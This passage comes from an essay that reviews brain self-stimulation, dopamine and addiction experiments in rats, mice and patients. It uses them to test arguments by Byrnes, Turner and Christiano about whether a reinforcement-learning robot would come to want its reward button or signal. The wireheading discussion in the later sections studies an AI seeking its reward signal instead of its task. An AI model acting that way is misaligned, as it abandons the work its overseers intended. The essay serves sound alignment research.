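This is good evidence that a reward signal can make a neutral event desirable without any natural reward. The substantia nigra result means that not every dopamine signal does this. That matters less for the robot, because its reward number feeds into the value function by design. A larger gap in the comparison is that the rats did nothing before the cue, so the experiment shows that a button press could gain value, but not how much of the credit would go to a job done before the press.

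The attraction also faded when the laser stopped following the cue. In a related part of the study, rats received 25 cues without the laser after training, and by the end of that one session their response had fallen to about its level on the first day. This supports Byrnes's claim that a robot would soon lose interest in a button that no longer worked or a video of a press.

### Rats drawn to something that hurts

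*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) tested whether brain stimulation could attract rats to something unpleasant. An electrified rod stuck out of the chamber wall. Whenever a rat came within 2 centimeters of the rod, a laser stimulated its central amygdala, a region that helps give things emotional importance. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could.

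The stimulated rats kept returning, and got an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched like the others, so the shocks apparently still hurt. When Warlow and colleagues put a barrier in the way, the rats climbed over it about five times in a 15-minute session. They also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, and did this over three times as often as they did for a sound from their home cage.

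Other rats in the same study could choose between sugar and cocaine, only one of which was paired with the stimulation. By the fourth day, they chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine, while control rats chose the two about equally. An experimenter can evidently make a rat strongly want one of two rewards by choosing when to switch on the laser.

In the rod experiment, the laser stimulation that attracted rats to an electrified rod failed to attract them to a wooden block or to a nearly identical rod with no current. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the laser is a reward and the rod inherits its value. Something about the shock, perhaps how much it aroused the rat or held its attention, seems to have been necessary. If the same applies to other learners, an unobtrusive button might gain less value than one that is hard to ignore.

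In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment and offered the rats the laser on its own. About 40% of the rats in the two groups drawn to the rod made no effort to get the laser, but they were nearly as attracted to the rod as the others. This is hard to explain if the rod attracted rats only because it predicted something they already wanted.

The attraction also depended on the laser staying on. Over the first three days, the rats in these groups touched the rod about 14 times a day on average, against fewer than 2 for the controls. Without the laser, contacts fell to about 22% of the earlier level in one group and under 15% in the other. The next day, with the laser back on, they rose to about 11. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the attraction stays strong only if the stimulation continues. However, a fast learner could show a similar drop, since each touch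 now brought only pain. The rats that ignored the laser by itself are therefore better evidence against simple value transfer.

These experiments also give some idea of how many presses the robot would need. Nguyen and Berridge's rats made about 15 contacts on the first day, so the attraction must have formed within one session, after a few encounters at most. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction* used an unpleasant noise instead of a reward, and the warning tone began to lower dopamine at the fifth pairing. In Flagel and colleagues' rats, however, the attraction to the lever grew over several sessions, or well over a hundred pairings. A few presses can therefore be enough for an animal brain, but may not be. The rats also had to discover what the lever meant, whereas Byrnes's robot understands buttons before the first press.

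### What dopamine teaches

Dopamine behaves like a temporal-difference error in some rats but not in others, which makes all of this harder to apply to the robot. If dopamine were simply the brain's version of that error, it would rise at an unexpected pellet, and the response would move from the pellet to the lever as the rat learned that the lever predicts food. Flagel and colleagues recorded this shift in sign-trackers. In goal-trackers, the response to the pellet stayed as strong as before, although they had learned equally well that the lever predicted food.

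They then gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug during the first seven sessions. In the eighth, without the drug, the goal-trackers behaved as if they had trained normally, but the sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever. Flagel and colleagues concluded that rats need normal dopamine signaling to learn to want the lever, but not to learn to predict food. This supports the rival theory of *incentive salience*, which holds that dopamine makes cues attractive and attention-grabbing. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review from April 2026, still says this theory better explains the difference between the two kinds of rat.

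Goal-trackers probably need some dopamine too, though less of their learning seems to depend on it. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that learning either response requires one type of dopamine receptor, D1, and that the two responses differ only in how they depend on another type, D2.

Two other papers challenge the standard account. In *The timing of action determines reward prediction signals*, Coddington and Dudman (2018) argue that an apparent prediction error can arise from two separate responses, one to the cue and one to the start of a movement, whose timing becomes more precise with learning. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews evidence that the dopamine signal also helps animals learn things other than value, such as which event follows which. If so, the same signal would train the robot's world-model as well as its value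 function.

Perhaps the most important result for the robot is that values can change without new pairings of cue and reward. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports that rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell at once after they had eaten as much as they wanted for half an hour. If the cue's value changed only when a reward differed from what was predicted, it could not have fallen yet. The rat seems to combine what the cue predicts with what it currently needs. A robot built the same way might lose interest in the button as soon as it understood that the wire was dead, whereas one using the simple temporal-difference rule would first have to see some presses fail.

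These disputes don't affect the calculations, because an engineer can give the robot a temporal-difference rule whether or not rats' brains use one. But they weaken inferences from rats' behavior to the robot's, especially the assumption that anything that predicts reward becomes correspondingly desirable.

### A visible button and a hidden one

If the robot sees the presses and the person rewards many different jobs, credit should go mainly to the press, as Byrnes predicts. The best evidence that a learner can come to work for such an event is from Saunders and colleagues' experiments with rats. The behavior of sign-trackers suggests that some of the desire may attach to earlier signs, so that the robot likes to see the person get up and walk to the wall.

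Byrnes's prediction is weakest when the robot has a single job and a person presses the button every time the job is done. If the thought of the tidy room stays active until the reward arrives, the value can move almost entirely from the press to the room. If forced to choose, the robot would then pick the tidy room over the press, at least at first.

If the person hides the button by Byrnes's freeze-and-restart method, the learner is thinking of trash dropping into the bin when the reward arrives, so that thought should get the credit. Experiments in rats give this some support. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, found that rats keep repeating an action that sets off dopamine stimulation even when no light or sound marks it, though they work much harder when such a cue is added. The drive to do the task when the button is hidden may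 therefore be weaker than the drive for button presses when it is visible.

Blocking also applies if the person hides the button at first and shows it later, because by then tidying already predicts the whole reward. The press gains no value, however often it appears, as long as the robot still has the tidied trash in mind when it sees the press. This protection lasts only while the person rewards familiar work. If the robot does a new job and sees a press, neither predicts the reward yet, so they split the credit. With a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the press rises from 0 to 5 in one round.

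## What brain self-stimulation in animals and people shows

The discovery of self-stimulation began late in 1953, when the psychologist James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander around an open area about five feet square. Whenever the rat approached one corner, Olds pressed a hand-held button, which the rat could not have known about, to send a brief current through the electrode. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from Olds's laboratory, he more or less expected the current to put the rat off, but it kept returning to the corner. He could soon lead it in any direction by stimulating it each time it took a step the right way.

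This rat was like a robot whose builder hides the button. It perceived nothing between reaching the corner and receiving the current, and it became attached to the corner. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then put a lever in the box so that rats could deliver the current themselves. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that one rat, with its electrode in the septal area towards the front of the brain, averaged 742 presses an hour while the current was on and almost none while it was off. A rat with this lever is the closest that animal research comes to a robot with its own reward button.

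### How much rats press

The rate of pressing depends heavily on where the electrode is. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave approximate rates for rats that received up to half a second of current per press.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
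| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Anterior forebrain | About 200 |

Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because they stepped on it when they looked out of the box's only opening. After that they pressed five times an hour or less. So even the slowest site in the table produced far more pressing than chance. But of 76 electrodes that Olds placed more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 led rats to stimulate themselves, 11 led them to avoid the current, and 29 did neither.

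Popular accounts tend to combine the most dramatic results. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, says some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In the 1958 paper, the rates near 5,000 come from rats that had the lever for one hour a day. Over a 48-hour session, a typical rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

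Olds found that rats became satiated with stimulation in some brain areas, including the septal area. One rat with septal electrodes pressed the lever 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. By contrast, a French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes a rat with septal electrodes that stimulates itself constantly and no longer takes time to eat.

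A better source for the claim about food is Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation* (1965). They gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some of the rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the session on stimulation that they would have starved. These rats wanted the current more than food at that moment, even though they badly needed to eat. But the schedule made choosing stimulation unusually dangerous, since a rat with food available all day could press for hours and eat afterwards.

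Olds measured how strongly rats wanted stimulation by making them cross an electrified floor for it. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross to another lever for three more. As the shocks to their feet increased, well-fed rats crossing for stimulation put up with far more pain than rats crossing for food after a day without eating. In some cases the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

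Even so, the animals' other drives affected how much they wanted the current. Hunger increased pressing at some brain sites, and male hormones increased it at others. One castrated rat ignored even a strong current when its hormone level was low, but worked for a much weaker one when the level was high.

Rats do not always seek as much current as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that delivered the same pulse, except that one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching levers occasionally, one rat kept the current within narrow limits for four hours and the other for six. They may have been avoiding discomfort. Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus a stronger current can spread to nearby cells whose stimulation is unpleasant, and rats then press less for a while. Raising the robot's reward number would not have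 this side effect.

### Why the pressing stops when the current does

Animals usually stop pressing the lever soon after the experimenter cuts the current. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) reports the same in mice that had learned to press for light stimulation of dopamine neurons. A trained rat may also ignore the lever at the start of a session until the experimenter gives it a free pulse, known as *priming*, and then press at full speed.

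In 1963 the psychologists Deutsch and Howarth proposed one theory to explain both facts. In their account, each pulse rewards the press that caused it and creates a brief desire for the next pulse. A rat that has gone without current for a while would therefore have no reason to press. If that were the whole explanation, neither the lever nor the stimulation would have lasting value for the animal.

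In an experiment by Olds, rats ran through a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains. He timed their first run each day, before they had received any current that day. The average fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and then 12 on the following days, so the rats evidently still wanted something at the end of the maze after a night without stimulation. Trained dogs have also pressed a lever before anyone had connected them to the stimulator.

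*Spatiotemporal integration in medial forebrain bundle stimulation* (1991) gives another reason to separate priming from desire. Good priming takes substantially more stimulation than a reward needs to keep an animal working as hard as it can. Since an animal can work that hard for pulses that prime it poorly, priming looks like a temporary excitement after very large rewards.

Another, simpler explanation for the quick stop is that when a rat has received current immediately after every press, the first failure is clear evidence that pressing no longer works. In the robot example, three failed presses removed most of a button's value. When experimenters reward only some of the presses, they can get rats to work for stimulation much as rats work for food.

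Animals seem to value a lever only while it works. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) swapped the working lever with the dead one for three mice, and the mice switched to the lever that now worked. But a robot that valued button presses for their own sake would also lose interest in a dead button, because its value function keeps learning. So the switch doesn't show whether the mice had wanted the lever press or the stimulation.

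A test with cocaine comes a little closer to separating them. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) trained mice to press a lever for light that made their dopamine neurons fire. In 45 minutes the mice normally pressed about 400 times and received 85 stimulations. After the highest dose of cocaine, which raises dopamine by another route, they pressed about 100 times and received about 30, although the lever worked as before. Cocaine usually makes rodents more active, so sluggishness probably doesn't explain the drop.

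The mice's behavior doesn't show that they wanted a certain inner state and used the lever only to reach it. People also want less food after a meal, but that doesn't mean they only ever wanted a full stomach.

Animals may also notice the stimulation itself, as they would a sound or a taste. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use artificial brain stimulation as a cue for where to go, even when they would not work to get it. Whether animals come to want the stimulation as a specific reward seems to depend on its strength. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) found that rats treated stimulation as a specific reward worth working for at 50 pulses a second, but not at 20, which is closer to a natural error signal. A signal can therefore be strong enough to teach an animal without becoming one of its goals.

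### Mice that keep going despite shocks

Experimenters can now use light to make dopamine neurons fire without activating their neighbours, which an electric current cannot do. This precision makes the new results harder to combine with the older ones from electrical stimulation. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* concludes that electrical stimulation can be rewarding without acting through dopamine neurons.

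All of Pascoli and colleagues' mice learned to stimulate themselves. Each lever press produced a flashing light and, five seconds later, the stimulation. After 12 days, most mice reached the daily limit of 80 stimulations well before the two-hour session ended. A month after their last session, some of the mice went back into the box and pressed the lever repeatedly, although it now produced only the flashing light.

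Other mice were then tested with punishment, a mild foot shock with every third stimulation. Pascoli and colleagues called a mouse resistant if it kept at least 80% of its earlier stimulations and sensitive if it gave up more than 80%. They ran the same test with cocaine and with sugar water. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, later repeated the stimulation test but sorted the mice somewhat differently.

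| What the mice worked for | Number of mice | Kept going despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation, Pascoli and colleagues | 34 | 23 |
| Cocaine, Pascoli and colleagues | 22 | 5 |
| Sugar water, Pascoli and colleagues | 13 | 0 |
| Dopamine stimulation, Yang and colleagues, first group | 20 | 6 |
| Dopamine stimulation, Yang and colleagues, second group | 20 | 6 |
| Dopamine stimulation, Yang and colleagues, third group | 24 | 12 |

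Pascoli and colleagues had adjusted the shock until it stopped mice from pressing for sugar water, and the mice had plenty of other food, so the zero for sugar water is less impressive than it looks. Comparing stimulation with cocaine is fairer, and suggests that directly stimulating dopamine neurons may be more addictive than the drug. Still, about three in ten of Pascoli and colleagues' mice gave up even direct stimulation, as did at least half the mice in each of Yang and colleagues' groups.

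The resistant mice did not want the stimulation more than the others did. In both laboratories, experimenters had earlier raised the number of presses or nose pokes needed for each stimulation until the mice gave up. Mice that later resisted punishment gave up at about the same point as the others. Yang and colleagues also found no difference in sensitivity to pain.

The difference seems to depend partly on how the brain weighs the reward against its drawbacks. When Pascoli and colleagues temporarily quietened the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, only 5 of 16 mice persisted, compared with 14 of the 16 without this treatment. *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports that strengthening the connection from this region to the dorsal striatum made mice that had stopped start pressing compulsively. Weakening it had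 the opposite effect in mice that had persisted.

Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that these mice were genetically identical, so inherited differences cannot explain why 60% persisted and 40% stopped. The researchers suggest that individual experience might explain the difference by changing gene activity. If something similar happened in artificial learners, a builder who tested one copy could not assume that another copy with the same design but a different history would accept the same penalties.

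### Sweet water and company

In most of these experiments, the animal had little to do except press the lever. Giving it a good alternative changes the results considerably. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between a lever that delivered a dose of cocaine and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats tried each lever twice before choosing. Of all the rats given this choice, 94% preferred the sweet water.

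Lenoir and colleagues tested several explanations that would have made the result less surprising:

- The rats weren't merely thirsty, since they preferred cocaine to plain water.
- The dose wasn't too small. Raising it sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, didn't change the preference.
- Cocaine takes about six seconds to work, but the rats still preferred saccharin when it arrived up to 18 seconds after the press.
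- Long experience of the drug didn't help it either. Eleven rats had six hours of access to cocaine a day for three weeks, and their daily intake more than tripled. None of them preferred cocaine when they could have saccharin.

Another 24 rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing. Once that other lever gave saccharin-sweetened water, most of them quickly switched to it. An animal can therefore work for a drug every day and still prefer a fairly ordinary reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* then measured the strength of this preference by requiring up to 16 times as many lever presses for sweet water as for cocaine, and concluded that most rats value cocaine less.

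Company can have the same effect. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro and colleagues, 2018) found that rats given a choice between another rat and methamphetamine or heroin strongly preferred the other rat. The rats had first lived in pairs and learned to work for access to a partner (*The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*). In a later experiment by Venniro's group with cocaine, every rat chose company every time, unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment (*What does a dollar mean to you?*).

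The preference for social interaction over drugs isn't universal. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports the opposite for alcohol in one common laboratory strain. But *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a review, finds that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have other options.

None of these experiments offered a choice between sweet water and direct stimulation of dopamine neurons, which seems to be harder to give up than cocaine. Routtenberg and Lindy's starving rats are a reason not to assume that animals would again choose the natural reward. Social rewards and stimulation do overlap in the brain, though. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats worked to stimulate the neurons that had been active when they met young rats.

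### People with electrodes, and people who take drugs

The best-known human cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who put electrodes in the brains of psychiatric and neurological patients from 1950. His paper *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963) describes a man with epilepsy who could stimulate several sites by pressing different buttons. The button he pressed most made him feel that he was about to recall a memory. The feeling irritated him, and he kept pressing to try to bring the memory back, though another button gave him more pleasure.

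Another patient, known as B-19, was a young gay man. In one three-hour session he stimulated himself about 1,500 times, and he protested when the staff took the device away. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan were trying to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. Critics have condemned this work for its aim, for risking brain surgery without good medical grounds, and for using vulnerable patients who were in a poor position to refuse. It is also weak evidence, because Heath studied few patients and had strong expectations about what they would feel.

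Researchers outside Heath's group also stimulated patients' brains. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* notes that detailed reports of what patients felt were scarce. Electrodes believed to be in the pathway that rats stimulate most had produced "extreme euphoria", while others had relieved pain or given a sense of well-being.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a clearer case of compulsion. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that the stimulation also caused erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back.

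This is the closest human case to a strong wireheading drive. She understood that a device was stimulating her brain, and she tried to increase its effect directly. Yet she sometimes wanted to be rid of it, so the stimulation had not overridden everything else she cared about. She was a single patient with chronic pain, so we can't tell from her case how common such a reaction would be.

Drug use is better evidence of how often people lose control. Medical Xpress cites clinical estimates that only one person in five moves from controlled to compulsive use, and Pascoli and colleagues give about the same figure for cocaine. So a few doses of an addictive drug do not reliably produce an addict. But the figure is a poor estimate of how many people want more of the drug, because someone can like cocaine very much and still care more about keeping a job.

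Some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease develop strong new desires for things in the outside world. Gambling and sex are the most common, but *True vignettes* describes a woman who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners. She bought several and went to look at them whenever she was in a department store, although she found the interest bizarre. A man began paying for professional cuddles. These are only anecdotes, and the drug acts for hours rather than after a particular event. Still, they fit the hidden-button case, in which changes to the reward system leave the learner wanting something it can see.

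### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behavior, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting the reward. He has argued since the late 1980s that when an animal presses a lever thousands of times in these experiments, the pressing is evidence of wanting rather than liking. Many accounts assume instead that the animal must be enjoying it. For example, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) says that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain".

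Berridge judges whether an animal likes a taste from its facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine still lick their lips when sugar reaches their tongues, so by this measure they like it. But they don't want it enough to get it, and they will starve unless someone feeds them.

*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when experimenters stimulated its lateral hypothalamus also pressed at high rates to stimulate itself. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current made food taste better. They watched rats' faces during the stimulation and found no increase in liking for sugar, even though the same current made the rats eat more.

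Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, let mice touch a metal spout to stimulate neurons in a part of the brain that receives dopamine. The mice worked hard to stimulate cells with one type of dopamine receptor and were ambivalent about stimulating cells with another. Like lever pressing, touching the spout measures wanting, and a mouse might do it with little pleasure, as Heath's patient did when he pressed his memory button.

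Animals can even press more than they need to for the reward. In Pascoli and colleagues' experiment, more than 30% of the mice's presses earned nothing, mostly because they came between the flashing light and the stimulation. When Wolff and Saunders added a light or sound to dopamine stimulation, their rats also made many more useless pokes while the laser was already on.

The robot has no obvious equivalent of liking. Its value function makes it pursue the button, but nothing in the design requires the reward to feel good when it arrives. If Berridge is right, the robot could still have a strong desire without liking, but one common argument that it would seek the signal itself would fail. The argument is that people and animals take drugs for the pleasure, and a robot would do the same. Much of their drug-taking could come from wanting the drug, or things connected with it, more than they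 enjoy it.

### A learner with nothing else to want

Byrnes's recipe removes competing drives before the first press. No one has tested an animal in that condition, but a rat alone in a bare box with one working lever comes fairly close. Such animals mostly behave as he predicts. Olds's rats learned to press within a minute or two when the electrode was in one of the best sites, and all of Pascoli and colleagues' mice also learned to press.

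The animals that held back had another concern, such as a painful shock, sweet water or another rat. A robot without such concerns would have little reason to stop. If it did not mind shocks, for example, it would keep pressing in the punishment test every time. The share of mice that keep pressing despite shocks and the share of drug users who become dependent (one in five) are therefore almost useless for estimating how many such robots would remain devoted to the button.

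Other features of the animal results would carry over less easily to a robot. Hunger and hormones made some stimulation more attractive, so removing an animal's other drives might also reduce its interest in the current. The robot's reward number, however, has the same effect on learning in all conditions unless an engineer decides otherwise. Direct stimulation may also be less like an ordinary button than like cocaine in Redish's model, in which the brain never learns to expect the whole reward. A robot's desire for the button could be stable and dominant without causing the frantic pressing seen in Olds's rats.

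The experiments also leave open whether a learner wants the button or the signal. An outside observer would say a rat pressing the lever is wireheading, but to the rat the lever is an object in the world that reliably leads to something it wants. The rat has no concept of the electrode, and nobody can offer it a choice between the lever press and the current in terms it would understand.

All of these animals and patients received the stimulation before they sought more of it. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal by chance, and they started sniffing in the corners and handling everything in their path only after the first pulse. Heath's and Portenoy's patients got their electrodes from doctors. This agrees with Byrnes's condition that the robot must experience some presses, and with Turner's advice to keep it away from the button early on. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a capable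 learner could decide to seek its reward signal before experiencing it, because a rat that has never felt the current cannot know that it exists.

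## When the learner forms beliefs about its own reward, and whether they change what it wants

Unlike a rat with an electrode in its brain, Byrnes's robot could form a concept of its reward signal, perhaps by working out that a number inside it rises whenever someone presses the button. Turner, Byrnes and Christiano disagree about what would happen next. They disagree partly about timing, since the robot's learning algorithm may already have attributed its rewards to other things by the time it forms this concept, and partly about whether a learner that knows about its reward signal will want it.

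### Three predictions about timing

Turner expects the order in which the robot learns concepts to make it less likely to value reward. The robot can't do anything without concepts of trash, bins and grippers, so early rewards strengthen those concepts before it has a concept of reward.

Byrnes is less sure. In a comment on Turner's essay, he imagined a learner whose first few rewards mostly came when it finished its task, so that finishing the task and getting reward usually happened together. He thought the learner might end up wanting the task, the reward or both, perhaps to different extents, and that predicting which was "complicated and a bit fraught".

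Christiano, whom Byrnes was answering, thinks it matters little whether the learner becomes attached to the task before it forms beliefs about its reward, because he expects training to keep favouring whatever earns more reward. On his view, an early attachment to the task is safe only if the reward matches the task perfectly.

### What a failed press would teach the robot

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which all the cues present share one prediction error, gives a rough idea of when the order matters. In a made-up example, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is one half. The robot has seen enough presses for the press to be worth 0.9 when it forms a new concept, "my reward number is high", which starts at 0.

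At the next press the robot has both the press and the high number in mind. Together they predict 0.9, so the error is 0.1 and each gains 0.05. The press is now worth 0.95 and the high number 0.05. These add up to 1, which leaves no error, so further presses don't change the values. Turner's argument from order works here, but it protects the robot's attachment to the press rather than to the tidying.

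If the robot had the concept before the first press, the press and the number in memory would have ended up with 0.5 each. That is a problem for Turner's argument, since a robot that has learned about rewards from videos may well start with the concept. But a press is much easier to notice than a number in memory. If the robot learned about the press six times as fast, the press would end up with 0.86 and the number with 0.14.

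Suppose the button has a loose contact, so that some presses don't reach the robot, and the robot can read its own number just before each correction to its value function. When a press fails, the robot has the press in mind but not a high number. No reward comes, so the press loses half its value, and the number's value doesn't change. The next working press brings the total back to 1, and the press and the number share that gain equally.

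| Failed presses so far, each followed by a working one | Value of the press | Value of the high number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After ten failures the order of the values has reversed, and eventually the press has no value. The head start doesn't change the long-run result, and the press being easier to notice affects only how quickly the learner reaches it. The same thing happens one step earlier in the chain when a person judges jobs badly and value moves from the task to the press. A builder who wants the robot to stay attached to the button therefore needs to make the button's wiring reliable.

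The calculation depends on the robot knowing, at the moment of correction, that its number is still low. If it finds out only afterwards, it will expect a high number at every press, including the failed ones. The two concepts then gain and lose value together, and the press keeps its lead of 0.9. Byrnes uses a similar point to explain why people don't end up caring only about feeling good, even though feeling good accompanies everything rewarding: the feeling comes slightly after the reward, so it can't predict the reward.

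The robot also needs a reason to credit the number rather than something else that distinguishes a working press from a failed one. A loose contact stops the current in the wire, so the current predicts the reward as well as the number does. The robot might also come to value "a press of a button with a good contact", which is still a desire for a press. If the plug at the robot's end sometimes came out too, the wire would lose its value in the same way, leaving fewer alternatives to the number.

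A learner that has tried everything available to it does not necessarily want reward as such. Byrnes once assumed that it would, but changed his mind after considering an AI that earns the most reward by recharging batteries under certain conditions. After enough training, the AI recharges them under exactly those conditions. It would behave the same way whether it was thinking about reward or simply liked recharging batteries under those conditions.

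### Knowing about cocaine without wanting it

Even if the robot forms an accurate belief about its reward signal, that belief may not make it want the signal. Byrnes gives himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, but he has read neuroscience papers about how it acts on the brain and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings. When he imagines taking some, though, he feels mostly neutral.

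He attributes this to the value function learning much from first-hand experience and very little from hearsay. He is therefore like the robot that could predict what a battery on the wire would lead to but still gave it a value of zero. He can even notice the mismatch between what he knows and the value he assigns without that value changing.

One person's introspection is weak evidence, and there is also evidence against it. Everyone addicted to cocaine once took a first dose, which no earlier dose can explain, and some of them presumably took it because of what they had heard. What people hear about a drug can lead them to try it when it connects the drug to something they already value, such as new experiences or the company of friends.

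Byrnes explores this with a story about a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend says e-cigarettes satisfy in every way that cigarettes do, and are cheaper and healthier. If the smoker believes this completely, it seems they would agree to switch for good without having tried one. In Byrnes's terms, the new concept becomes attractive through its links to things the smoker already likes. But one of those things may be smoking an actual cigarette, which an e-cigarette can't provide, so the smoker might refuse.

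Learning about the reward signal matters most to the robot if the signal leads to something it already wants. A robot that values button presses can't get more of them by changing a number in memory, so knowing about the signal doesn't help it. A robot that had come to value a general feeling of satisfaction might react quite differently on learning where the feeling came from.

### Why a weak drive is hard to avoid

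Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have a weak wireheading drive by default, though probably not a strong one. A learner that understands itself will sometimes be thinking about its reward when reward arrives, and credit assignment will then give the concept of reward some value.

A habit can have the same effect. Byrnes first reached for his phone as a means of checking social media, and reaching for it became an urge. He thinks the brain makes no fundamental distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself. So if the robot often planned by working out what would raise its number, it could come to like raising the number for its own sake.

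He thinks it would be difficult to prevent this altogether. A builder could try to control when credit is assigned, or restrict which concepts the value function can use. If that failed, someone might have to find the concept of reward inside the trained network and disconnect it from the value function by hand.

By contrast, Byrnes calls avoiding a strong drive "trivial and automatic", because it only requires credit assignment to have given value, at least once, to something other than reward. This is true largely because he defines a strong drive as one for which the learner would sacrifice anything. In the last row of the table above, the high number is worth 0.95 and the press 0.05. That robot would choose the number over a press every time, but its drive counts as weak because it still cares about something else. The same label covers a person who enjoys a comfortable chair. Safety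 depends on how the value of the signal compares with the value of everything else, and Byrnes's argument doesn't settle that.

The comparison with people is also open to doubt. People's desire for their children to succeed and their fear of death don't look to Christiano like products of reinforcement learning on an inner reward. If he is right, some of what keeps people from living for pleasure may come from another source, which a robot trained only by its button would lack.

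### Thirsty rats that had to learn what they would like

Experiments on rats can test whether an animal's desires change as soon as its circumstances do, or only after it experiences the result. Byrnes compares two such experiments in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) because they seem to contradict each other.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the drink during the test. The sugar water would have helped with their thirst, but these rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats had earlier been given both pellets and sugar water while thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage. In the test, they pressed the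 lever much more than they pulled the chain. Psychologists call this kind of learning *incentive learning*.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same pattern when rats went from hungry to full. After moderate training, full rats pressed for pellets as much as hungry ones, unless they had eaten the pellets while full between training and the test. But after very long training, full rats pressed somewhat less whether or not they had done so.

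These results support Byrnes's claim that values depend on first-hand experience, but they match the cocaine example less well than they seem to. Byrnes knows that cocaine would feel intense and still doesn't want it, whereas the inexperienced rats behaved as if they had no idea that sugar water would be especially good when they were thirsty. The experiment shows that rats sometimes have to learn what they will like. Because nobody can tell a rat this in advance, it can't show whether a rat that already knew would want the sugar water.

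### Rats that wanted salt at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found almost the opposite. Their rats had never been short of salt. Occasionally a small metal lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, accompanied by a sound, and then a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to hate the lever, and one pressed itself against the far wall whenever the lever appeared.

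Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it. Intense salt had always tasted disgusting to them, so they couldn't have learned from experience that they would now like it.

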